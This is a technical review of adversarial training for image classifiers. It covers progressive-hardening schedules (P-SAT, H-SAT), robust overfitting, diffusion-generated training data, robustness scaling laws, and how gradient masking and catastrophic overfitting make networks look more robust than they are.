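*Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (Sitawarin and colleagues, 2020), which gave progressive hardening its name, uses a more gradual measure. Its abstract describes one method, which stops each attack at a set level of difficulty. The 2021 version, *SAT* (smoothed adversarial training), has two methods, P-SAT, which measures difficulty by probabilities, and H-SAT, which measures it by curvature.

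P-SAT looks at the gap between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the correct class. If f_j is the probability that the network assigns to class j and y is the correct class, the attack solves:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta) \le \lambda$$

The gap is −1 when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, 0 when the correct class ties with the strongest wrong one, and 1 when the network assigns probability 1 to a wrong class. With λ = 0, the attack can push an image only as far as the boundary between classes. Setting λ = 1 removes this limit, which gives ordinary adversarial training.

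With two classes, the limit on the gap is also a limit on the loss. Let p be the probability of the correct class, so that the wrong class has probability 1 − p. Then:

$$(1-p) - p \le \lambda \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p \ge \frac{1-\lambda}{2} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; -\log p \le -\log\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

| λ | Lowest probability of the correct class | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
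| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

The attack can therefore use ordinary PGD and stop once the loss passes the cap, because further increases don't count. In practice, P-SAT keeps the step that crosses the cap, so the image's loss ends up slightly above it. The network then trains on that actual loss.

The formula is exact only for two classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct class has a probability of 0.2, the strongest wrong class has 0.3, and the other eight share the rest. The gap is 0.1, but the loss is 1.61, about twice the two-class cap of 0.80 for λ = 0.1. Sitawarin and colleagues still use the same stopping rule as an approximation.

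The case of λ = 0 also suggests why P-SAT can prevent collapse. If the correct class is at least as probable as every other, then with ten classes its probability is at least one tenth, so the loss is at most ln 10. A collapsed network, which ignores the image and gives every class the same probability, has a loss of exactly ln 10. Early in training, the attack therefore can't push the loss above that of a collapsed network, apart from the small overshoot.

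In one of the paper's schedules, λ stays at 0 until epoch 30 and then rises linearly to 1 at epoch 70 of 100. Others raise it in three jumps. Even while λ is constant, the perturbations grow as the network becomes more robust, because a larger change is needed before the gap reaches the limit. So P-SAT adapts to the network's progress, but someone still has to choose the schedule for λ.

### Why a smaller radius gives a smoother loss surface

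Sitawarin and colleagues explain the benefit of easy attacks through the loss surface, the loss as a function of the network's weights. Training works best on a smooth surface, where a small change in the weights changes the gradient only a little. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, showed how attacks can break this smoothness. If L_ε is the average worst-case loss at radius ε, and θ₁ and θ₂ are two settings of the weights, then:

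$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon B$$

The constant A limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights, and B limits how quickly it changes with the input. In ordinary training ε is zero, so weights that are close together have similar gradients. With an attack, the second term remains however close the weights are, because a tiny update can move the worst adversarial example from one side of the permitted range to the other, a distance of up to 2ε. A smaller ε therefore lowers the limit on how far the gradient can jump. The formula gives an upper limit, so a network's loss surface may be smoother than the formula suggests.

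Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one weight θ and one input x = 1. Its loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. The attacker can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and raises the loss most by choosing 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0.

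Without an attack, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 is 0.5 on both sides. At ε = 0.6 it is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so training still moves θ in the useful direction, though more slowly once θ is negative. At ε = 1.2 it is −0.1 on the left and 1.1 on the right. The loss is then lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives the same answer to every input, so no schedule could make this model useful at full strength. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to every linear classifier once the radius is large enough.

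The linear result need not hold for deep networks, but experiments on them looked similar. When Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with large perturbation radii, the gradients were small at first and the network was slow to leave its starting point. Near the end of training, the gradients stayed large and the loss surface around the final weights was more sharply curved. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the smoothness of the loss depends on the attack's constraints, and that at some points there may be no bound on how fast the gradient changes.

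Starting with a small radius therefore makes sense when a network is likely to get stuck early. It should help less where ordinary adversarial training already works, because a schedule that ends at full strength ends on the same rough surface.

Liu and colleagues' test of a linear radius ramp at 8/255 only partly fits this. On VGG, an older type of image network, the ramp raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and left robust accuracy at about 41.5% under the strongest of five attacks. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy barely changed, while robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.3%. Pang and colleagues found no such gain on the same type of network with somewhat different settings.

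### Measuring curvature directly

H-SAT measures difficulty by the curvature of the loss surface, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the surface bends upwards most. H-SAT begins by limiting the attack on images where this curvature is high.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so H-SAT estimates the curvature without computing the matrix. It moves the weights a tiny distance along the gradient and measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction. It then ranks the images in the batch by curvature and, at each PGD step, changes only the fraction λ with the lowest values. λ starts at 0.8 and reaches 1 by epoch 30, so at first each step changes about 102 of the 128 images in a batch.

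H-SAT's curvature estimate is slow to compute and fairly rough. H-SAT takes about 50% more computing time than ordinary adversarial training, while P-SAT takes slightly less. To save time, H-SAT uses the average gradient of a group of images instead of each image's own gradient. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between estimated and exact curvature was 0.61 to 0.65.

Both methods reached smoother parts of the loss surface. After the learning rate fell at epoch 40, P-SAT had the lowest curvature, followed by H-SAT and then ordinary training. It is less clear whether this made the networks generalise better. The gap between training and test robust accuracy was 2.42 points for ordinary training, 2.33 for P-SAT and 2.08 for H-SAT. Sitawarin and colleagues describe this order as consistent with the curvature results, but P-SAT had the lowest curvature without having the smallest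 gap. Its gap was also within the margin of error of ordinary training.

### What the schedules gained under AutoAttack

Sitawarin and colleagues compared the methods under AutoAttack, and for every method they kept the weights with the best robust accuracy on validation images. Imagenette is a ten-class selection of larger photographs from ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent:

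| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary | DAT | H-SAT | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 86.72 / 45.38 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 86.84 / 50.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-20 | 80.67 / 45.19 | 81.83 / 42.97 | 81.85 / 44.88 | 83.99 / 44.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ResNet-20 | 63.66 / 23.78 | 57.28 / 18.94 | 64.27 / 23.19 | 66.99 / 22.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | ResNet-20 | 41.68 / 15.21 | 31.21 / 14.36 | 49.85 / 13.35 | 52.58 / 12.24 |
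| Imagenette, 16/255 | ResNet-34 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 66.20 / 30.30 | 69.10 / 35.45 | 72.20 / 31.25 |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | ResNet-34 | 42.55 / 21.05 | 52.50 / 24.50 | 47.50 / 27.75 | 62.15 / 20.00 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small network | 98.07 / 85.47 | 98.93 / 92.24 | 99.01 / 80.71 | 99.16 / 92.00 |
| MNIST, 0.45 | Small network | 11.22 / 11.22 | 97.98 / 65.71 | 98.35 / 54.10 | 97.87 / 58.50 |

P-SAT had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in every row, but its robust accuracy was higher in half the rows and lower in the rest. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, for example, it gained almost 11 points on clean images and lost 3 under attack. On CIFAR-100, it gained about 2 points on clean images with one network and about 6 with the other, and at most one point of robust accuracy with either. Customized Adversarial Training, another scheduled method in the same comparison, scored 0% on MNIST under AutoAttack.

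Sitawarin and colleagues score each method by the sum of its clean and robust accuracy, and P-SAT scores highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that other weightings are possible. Someone who expects constant attacks would not give up 3 points of robust accuracy to gain 11 on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training at a slightly smaller radius would also tend to raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, but the comparison doesn't include it. Some of P-SAT's gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from a trade-off that doesn't require a schedule.

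The Imagenette results are harder to explain this way. At 16/255, P-SAT gained 23 points on clean images and 3 under attack, while H-SAT gained 20 on clean images and more than 7 under attack. Since both measures improved, ordinary training must have missed a much better solution that the same network could represent.

The clearest case of collapse is on MNIST at a radius of 0.45, just below half the brightness range, the point at which every image can be turned uniform grey. Ordinary training produced a model that gave the same output for every digit, while models trained with any of the three schedules classified more than half the test images correctly under AutoAttack. DAT did best, at 65.71%, so P-SAT's difficulty measure was not needed to avoid collapse.

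Sitawarin and colleagues also tried other optimisers, learning rates and random seeds, but couldn't get ordinary training to work on MNIST at a radius of 0.35 or more. Yet Liu and colleagues trained a different small network at a constant radius of 0.4, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on clean images and 80.4% under a black-box attack. Whether training collapses at these radii therefore depends on the network and the training settings as well as on the schedule.

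P-SAT's one-point gain on the WideResNet also looks small compared with the effect of training settings. RobustBench lists the progressive hardening model at 50.72% robust accuracy, almost exactly the paper's figure. But Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% using ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, though with slightly lower clean accuracy. They also found that a small change in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could change robust accuracy by more than 7 points.

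### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly used schedules to save computing time or to help training get started. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025), a schedule of imprecise attacks followed by more exact ones matched the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training with less computation. *Generalist++* (2025) still uses Friendly training as a baseline under AutoAttack, and groups it with methods for improving clean accuracy. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) applies a schedule to changes in a network's weights rather than its inputs, and reports that increasing these changes gradually during training worked better than keeping them constant, especially when the changes were large.

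Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive recent test in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They took networks pretrained on other images without attacks and used adversarial training to adapt them to a new task. Their schedule keeps the attack radius at zero for 12 epochs, raises it linearly until epoch 37 and holds it there until epoch 50. They tried it with six networks on five datasets.

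With a constant radius, the networks were slow to start learning the new task. At 4/255, one network began to learn everyday objects around epoch 10, car models around epoch 25 and aircraft types only after epoch 30. The network lost more clean accuracy when the delay was longer.

The schedule often prevented this. At 8/255, it raised the clean accuracy of a Swin Transformer, a network that processes images in patches, from 4.2% to 69.2% on aircraft, and its robust accuracy from 2.7% to 22.4%. On the easier everyday objects, clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 80.3%, but robust accuracy only from 38.1% to 38.7%. On dog breeds, clean accuracy rose 14 points, while robust accuracy fell by more than 2. Clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. Robust accuracy fell in nine of them at 4/255 and in three at 8/255.

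The schedule was much less useful for networks that were already robust. A robust ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy on aircraft at 4/255 but lost 12.3 points of robust accuracy. Most of these tests used a ten-step form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Given how much Pang and colleagues' results changed under AutoAttack, small differences in robust accuracy deserve some caution.

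Ngnawé and colleagues also tested whether the order of the attacks mattered by drawing a random radius between zero and the maximum for each epoch. Training still often went badly, except on easy datasets such as the everyday objects, so a lower average radius was not enough. But random draws can also produce a large radius in the first few epochs, when it does the most harm.

Finally, they began raising the radius only when accuracy on clean validation images had levelled off, rather than at a fixed point in training. This still prevented collapse, but robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than with the fixed schedule in all 12 comparisons. The measured schedule reached the full radius only at the end of training, while the fixed one spent its last 13 epochs there. Having less training at the full radius may explain the lower accuracy better than the use of measurement does.

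## How far has ordinary adversarial training gone without a schedule?

Since 2020, adversarial training at a fixed radius has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 53% to about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Most of the gain came from generated training images, larger networks and more computing power. For comparison, P-SAT gained one point over ordinary adversarial training on the same WideResNet.

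### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Cai and colleagues designed their curriculum because robust accuracy on test images rose and then fell during ordinary adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Robust accuracy also fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the radius was 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it, and they lowered the peak accuracy.

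The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to find that point. On a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, just below the true peak of 53.3%.

Rice and colleagues then compared early stopping with TRADES, a newer method with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. With the same architecture and 20-step test attack, PGD training reached 57.7% at its best point. The reported TRADES result also came from stopping early, just after the learning rate dropped. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains that newer methods had reported over PGD training.

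The weights for the TRADES comparison were chosen using test images, which slightly inflates the result, and the only attack tested was PGD. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) collects AutoAttack scores from RobustBench that also show little advantage for a schedule. Early-stopped PGD training scores 53.42% and Friendly training scores 53.51%, though the early-stopped network is larger.

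Robust overfitting also complicates any test of progressive hardening. A schedule delays training at full strength, so it may delay overfitting too. If an experiment compares only the final weights, the scheduled network can score higher just because it has had less time to overfit. Sitawarin et al. and Pang et al. avoided this problem by choosing the best weights for every method.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, cutting patches out of the training images, and blending pairs of images. None of these clearly improved on early stopping, but adding 500,000 outside photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raised robust accuracy at the best point in training to 59.8%.

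### Generated training images

Wang, Pang and colleagues added generated images to the classifier's training data. The images came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps. They trained it on the same CIFAR-10 training images as the classifier, so they didn't have to collect any more. For their set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each training batch contained 30% original and 70% generated images. An epoch still covered 50,000 images, so it took no longer than without the generated images.

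They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images:

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
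| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappeared, robust accuracy at the best point rose by more than eight points, and clean accuracy rose by about six.

This result weakens Cai and colleagues' original case for a curriculum. They blamed the decline on training against one strong attack from the start, but here the decline vanished even though the attack stayed the same. A shortage of data explains the decline better. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from schedules at much larger radii, where training can collapse before overfitting becomes a problem.

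More data also made longer training worthwhile. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy with 50 million generated images.

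It is less clear why the generated images help so much, given that the diffusion model learned from the same photographs. Image quality matters, at least up to a point. When Wang, Pang and colleagues used only five generation steps, which produced poor images, robust accuracy was 57.78%, against 63.35% with twenty steps. They suggest that the generated set includes images that are hard to classify robustly. Huang, Chen and Lin (*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, 2026) point instead to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and doubt that image quality is the main reason they help.

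Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model to guide training. They add a small amount of noise to a training image, pass it through the diffusion model and record the model's internal activations. An extra term in the classifier's loss encourages it to produce similar features from the attacked version of that image. Without any generated images, this raised a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% on clean images and from 55.27% to 57.71% under AutoAttack. With 20 million generated images and a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose by only about half a point. A schedule's one-point gain on the original images might shrink in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

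### How much further can scale go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more images could take this approach. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic generated images, it is:

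$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term, 0.48, remains however large N and D become. A second fit, which converts loss to accuracy, gives a corresponding limit of about 90%.

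The formula was useful for choosing a network. With the same training compute as Wang, Pang and colleagues' best model, a network less than a third the size reached 71.59%, almost a point more. The best result came from a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, which scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people with this approach would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That estimate extrapolates very far from runs of around 10^21 operations, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

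Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could classify the attacked images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 of them. Assuming people could classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

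So a change of 8/255 is not always harmless when the attacker targets a robust network. The human limit of about 90% agrees with the formula's limit, but it comes from only three people, all from the team. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might have lowered the human score further.

### Do the leading recipes increase attack strength?

Bartoldson and colleagues use Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe with changes to the network, data and batch sizes. The attack takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and these settings stay fixed throughout training, although the learning rate follows a schedule. Huang and colleagues use the same attack settings and list two other recent methods built on this recipe.

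Explicit schedules for strengthening the attack were already uncommon in 2020. Pang and colleagues tabulated the settings of 21 methods that year and marked only two as using a warm-up for the attack. One was Cai and colleagues' curriculum, and the other raised the perturbation radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. The table also includes DAT and Friendly training, whose attacks grow stronger during training because their stopping rules let the attacks run longer.

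Robust accuracy rose by 20 points with recipes that kept attack strength fixed, though increasing the strength gradually might still improve them.

### Where results stand

As of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy in VanillaBench is 75.28%, and the average of 53.44% is about what early-stopped PGD training reached in 2020. The main steps since then were:

| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
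|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 1 million generated images (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 50 million generated images (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 500 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Filtering added after training (*MeanSparse*) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
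| Guidance from a diffusion model (Huang and colleagues) | Vision transformer | 95.13% | 72.03% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) achieved the record by adding a filter before each activation function in an adversarially trained network, not by improving the training. The filter uses the mean and spread of each channel's values over the training set to suppress small variations around the mean. This flattens the response near the mean, as rounding does, and flat regions can mislead attacks that follow gradients. Testing with adaptive attacks therefore matters more for the last 1.6 points than for the rest of the score.

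The newest model in VanillaBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind research. Huang and colleagues' 2026 result has higher clean accuracy than the record holder but is about three points less robust.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean inputs. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary classifier by 5.85 points on average, about half the 12.0-point gap for all 98 models. After matching architectures, Bunzel found a gap of 7.6 points, or 7.9 for the 41 models with an exact match. On CIFAR-100, the gap to ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture is 17.5 points.

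Even the matched comparison may understate how much clean accuracy the best robust models lose. Many of the largest robust networks have no published ordinary counterpart, so Bunzel substitutes a related one. For example, Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 is only 2.1 points behind its substitute, a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy. But the substitute is much smaller and was trained without generated images. An ordinary network with the same size and training data as the robust one might well do better.

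Permanently weakening the attacks on some images may reduce this loss of clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that a change of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on just these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. Some of Friendly training's gain in clean accuracy may come from the same effect, since it also uses weaker attacks on images near a class boundary, even at the end of training.

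### What the attacks cost

Adversarial training with k-step PGD takes k + 1 gradient passes per update instead of one, so ten steps take 11 passes.

This overstates the difference in computing time, because the attack needs gradients only for the image and can skip those for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore count in units of one forward pass through the network. An ordinary update costs about 3 units, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradients. Each PGD step costs about 2, and the TRADES method adds 7 more for its clean outputs, its loss and the weight update:

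$$\text{cost per update} \approx 2k + 7$$

An update with ten PGD steps takes 27 units of compute, nine times as much as an ordinary update. The PGD steps account for 20 of those units, and a schedule can reduce only that part. A schedule that increases the radius but keeps ten steps doesn't reduce the compute.

Suppose instead the number of steps rises evenly from zero to ten over a fraction r of training and then stays at ten. The average saving is 10r units out of 27, or about 0.37r. A ramp over the first tenth of training would save about 4%, and one over the first half about 19%. Even a ramp lasting the whole run would save only 37%, and it would leave almost no time for training at full strength.

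A lab could use that 37% to train a larger network on more images. I estimate that this would add about half a percentage point of robust accuracy at the scale of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, if the weaker attacks did no harm. The estimate uses their formula, adjusted for the quality of their generated images.

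## Why can a hardened classifier look robust when it is not?

In adversarial training, the loss can be low because no adversarial examples remain within the radius or because the attack no longer finds the ones that do. The second case is usually gradient masking. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) describes masking as breaking attacks by making the gradient useless, for example too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, and notes that a defender may do this unknowingly. Training against one-step attacks often causes gradient masking, and training against ten-step attacks sometimes does.

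### Two ways to lower the training loss

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single input value, which an attacker may move by up to 1 in either direction. The classifier makes a mistake when the probability of the correct class falls below one half, which happens when the loss rises above 0.69. At the original input, the loss is 0.05 and slopes gently upwards to the right. A one-step attack therefore moves the full distance to the right, where the loss is 0.1 and the correct class still has a probability of about 90%. To the left, within the allowed distance, the loss peaks at 2.0, where the correct class has a probability of only 14%. The attack misses this adversarial example because it moves in the opposite direction.

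Now suppose that earlier in training the slope pointed left and the attack landed near the peak. Two different changes to the network would bring the training loss down to 0.1:

| Change to the network | Loss the attack finds | Highest loss within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| The peak disappears | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The slope at the input turns to the right | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The training loss is the same in both rows, but only the first network is robust.

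Taking more steps doesn't help if the attack still starts at the original input, because each small step also goes right. A random start might help. If the loss rises towards the peak from every point left of −0.2, a random start lands in that region 40% of the time, and small steps then climb to the peak. Ten random starts would all miss the region only 0.6% of the time. An image has thousands of values instead of one, so its peaks can be much harder to find.

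Each weight update holds the perturbation fixed and lowers the loss at that one point, regardless of where the next attack will go. This can turn the slope as a side effect. Once the slope has turned, the peak no longer contributes to the training loss, so nothing pushes it down.

### Label leaking

An early sign of trouble appeared in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet. After training on FGSM examples, the network classified FGSM examples much more accurately than clean images.

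A hardened classifier can look robust because of what Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. A single FGSM step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to read the correct label from the change. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack used the true label but wrongly when it didn't. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. When Kurakin and colleagues went back to the MNIST network from the 2014 FGSM paper, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak removed.

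The main experiments instead used a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and pushes each image towards the class the network rates least likely. At a radius of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images. Under an iterative version of the same attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, against 0.7% for a network with ordinary training. Preventing the attack from leaking the correct label had therefore not made the network robust.

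*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports a more extreme case. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a radius of 16/255 correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack at half that radius.

### A solution that defeats only the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training can end this way. For a sufficiently flexible network, they argue, the training objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. With x′ for the FGSM example, the robust kind satisfies

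$$L(\theta, x', y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

and the other kind, which they call degenerate, satisfies

$$L(\theta, x', y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

To find out which kind Kurakin and colleagues' network had reached, they compared the one-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack produced 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient size grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradients hadn't vanished, but they had become a poor guide to where the loss was high.

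Two simple attacks exposed the problem. The first used one-step examples computed on a different, undefended network. The hardened network misclassified 36.3% of these, but only 26.6% of those computed from its own gradients, so an attacker who knew less about the network did better. The second attack took a small random step before computing the gradient, and raised the error rate to 64.8%. Taking both steps along the gradient raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the network's own gradient.

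The attack became weaker when its examples were computed on the hardened network, and those examples were also less effective against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3. So learning to recognise the perturbations from its own training does not fully explain why the hardened network looked robust.

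Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, Ensemble Adversarial Training, generates some of the attacked images using other, pre-trained networks that stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken those examples, because they don't depend on its weights. For Inception v3, adding two fixed networks cut the worst error rate under attacks transferred from unseen networks from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. For a larger network, the worst error rate under these attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%.

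The one-step attack also regained some strength, reaching 13% of the iterative attack's loss instead of 7%. But white-box attackers, who have the network's weights, succeeded about as often as before when they used several steps. The method does protect against attacks crafted on other networks, which is useful when the weights are secret.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it is so much cheaper than PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could work after all if each attack started from a random point within the radius. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts:

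| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

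They named the collapse to zero "catastrophic overfitting". It happens partway through training, so stopping early partly rescued the two failed versions, which then kept 39% and 40% accuracy under PGD but only about 71% on clean images.

The size of the perturbations may explain part of the pattern. A step of 8 levels from a random point changes each value by 6 levels on average, because many values start on the far side of the original value and end short of the edge of the allowed range. With a step of 10 levels, the average change is 6.9. With a step of 16 levels, every value ends at the edge, as in plain FGSM, and these are the two versions that collapsed. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to this restricted set of perturbations.

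Unlike robust overfitting, this collapse comes with a jump in accuracy under the training attack, on both training and test images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this jump around epoch 13, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD drops. The network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the images. The paper also reports this collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

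A developer who tests only with FGSM would therefore prefer the broken network. Gomes compared two networks trained on FGSM at 8/255, only one of which had collapsed:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 67.0% | 33.5% | 26.0% |
| Collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |

Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls rapidly. A full-size step can therefore go in the right direction but jump over the peak, whereas in the one-dimensional example the attack went in the wrong direction.

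If so, a collapsed network should resist some step sizes better than others. *SORA* found that after a collapse, accuracy under FGSM peaks near a particular perturbation size, which grows with the training radius. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained at one fixed radius became robust only to perturbations of that size. When they instead drew a random radius for each image, the network still had almost no resistance to their strongest iterative attack.

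### Why the gradient stops being useful

One step works well when the gradient points in roughly the same direction everywhere within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the success or failure of FGSM training to this property, which they call gradient alignment. Their remedy, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point η away and penalises any difference in direction:

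$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

The penalty is 0 when both gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Adding it to the training loss prevented the collapse but slowed training, because the penalty is computed from gradients and must itself be differentiated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts did not reliably prevent the collapse, and that "free" adversarial training, a low-compute method that uses each gradient to update both the image and the weights, can collapse too.

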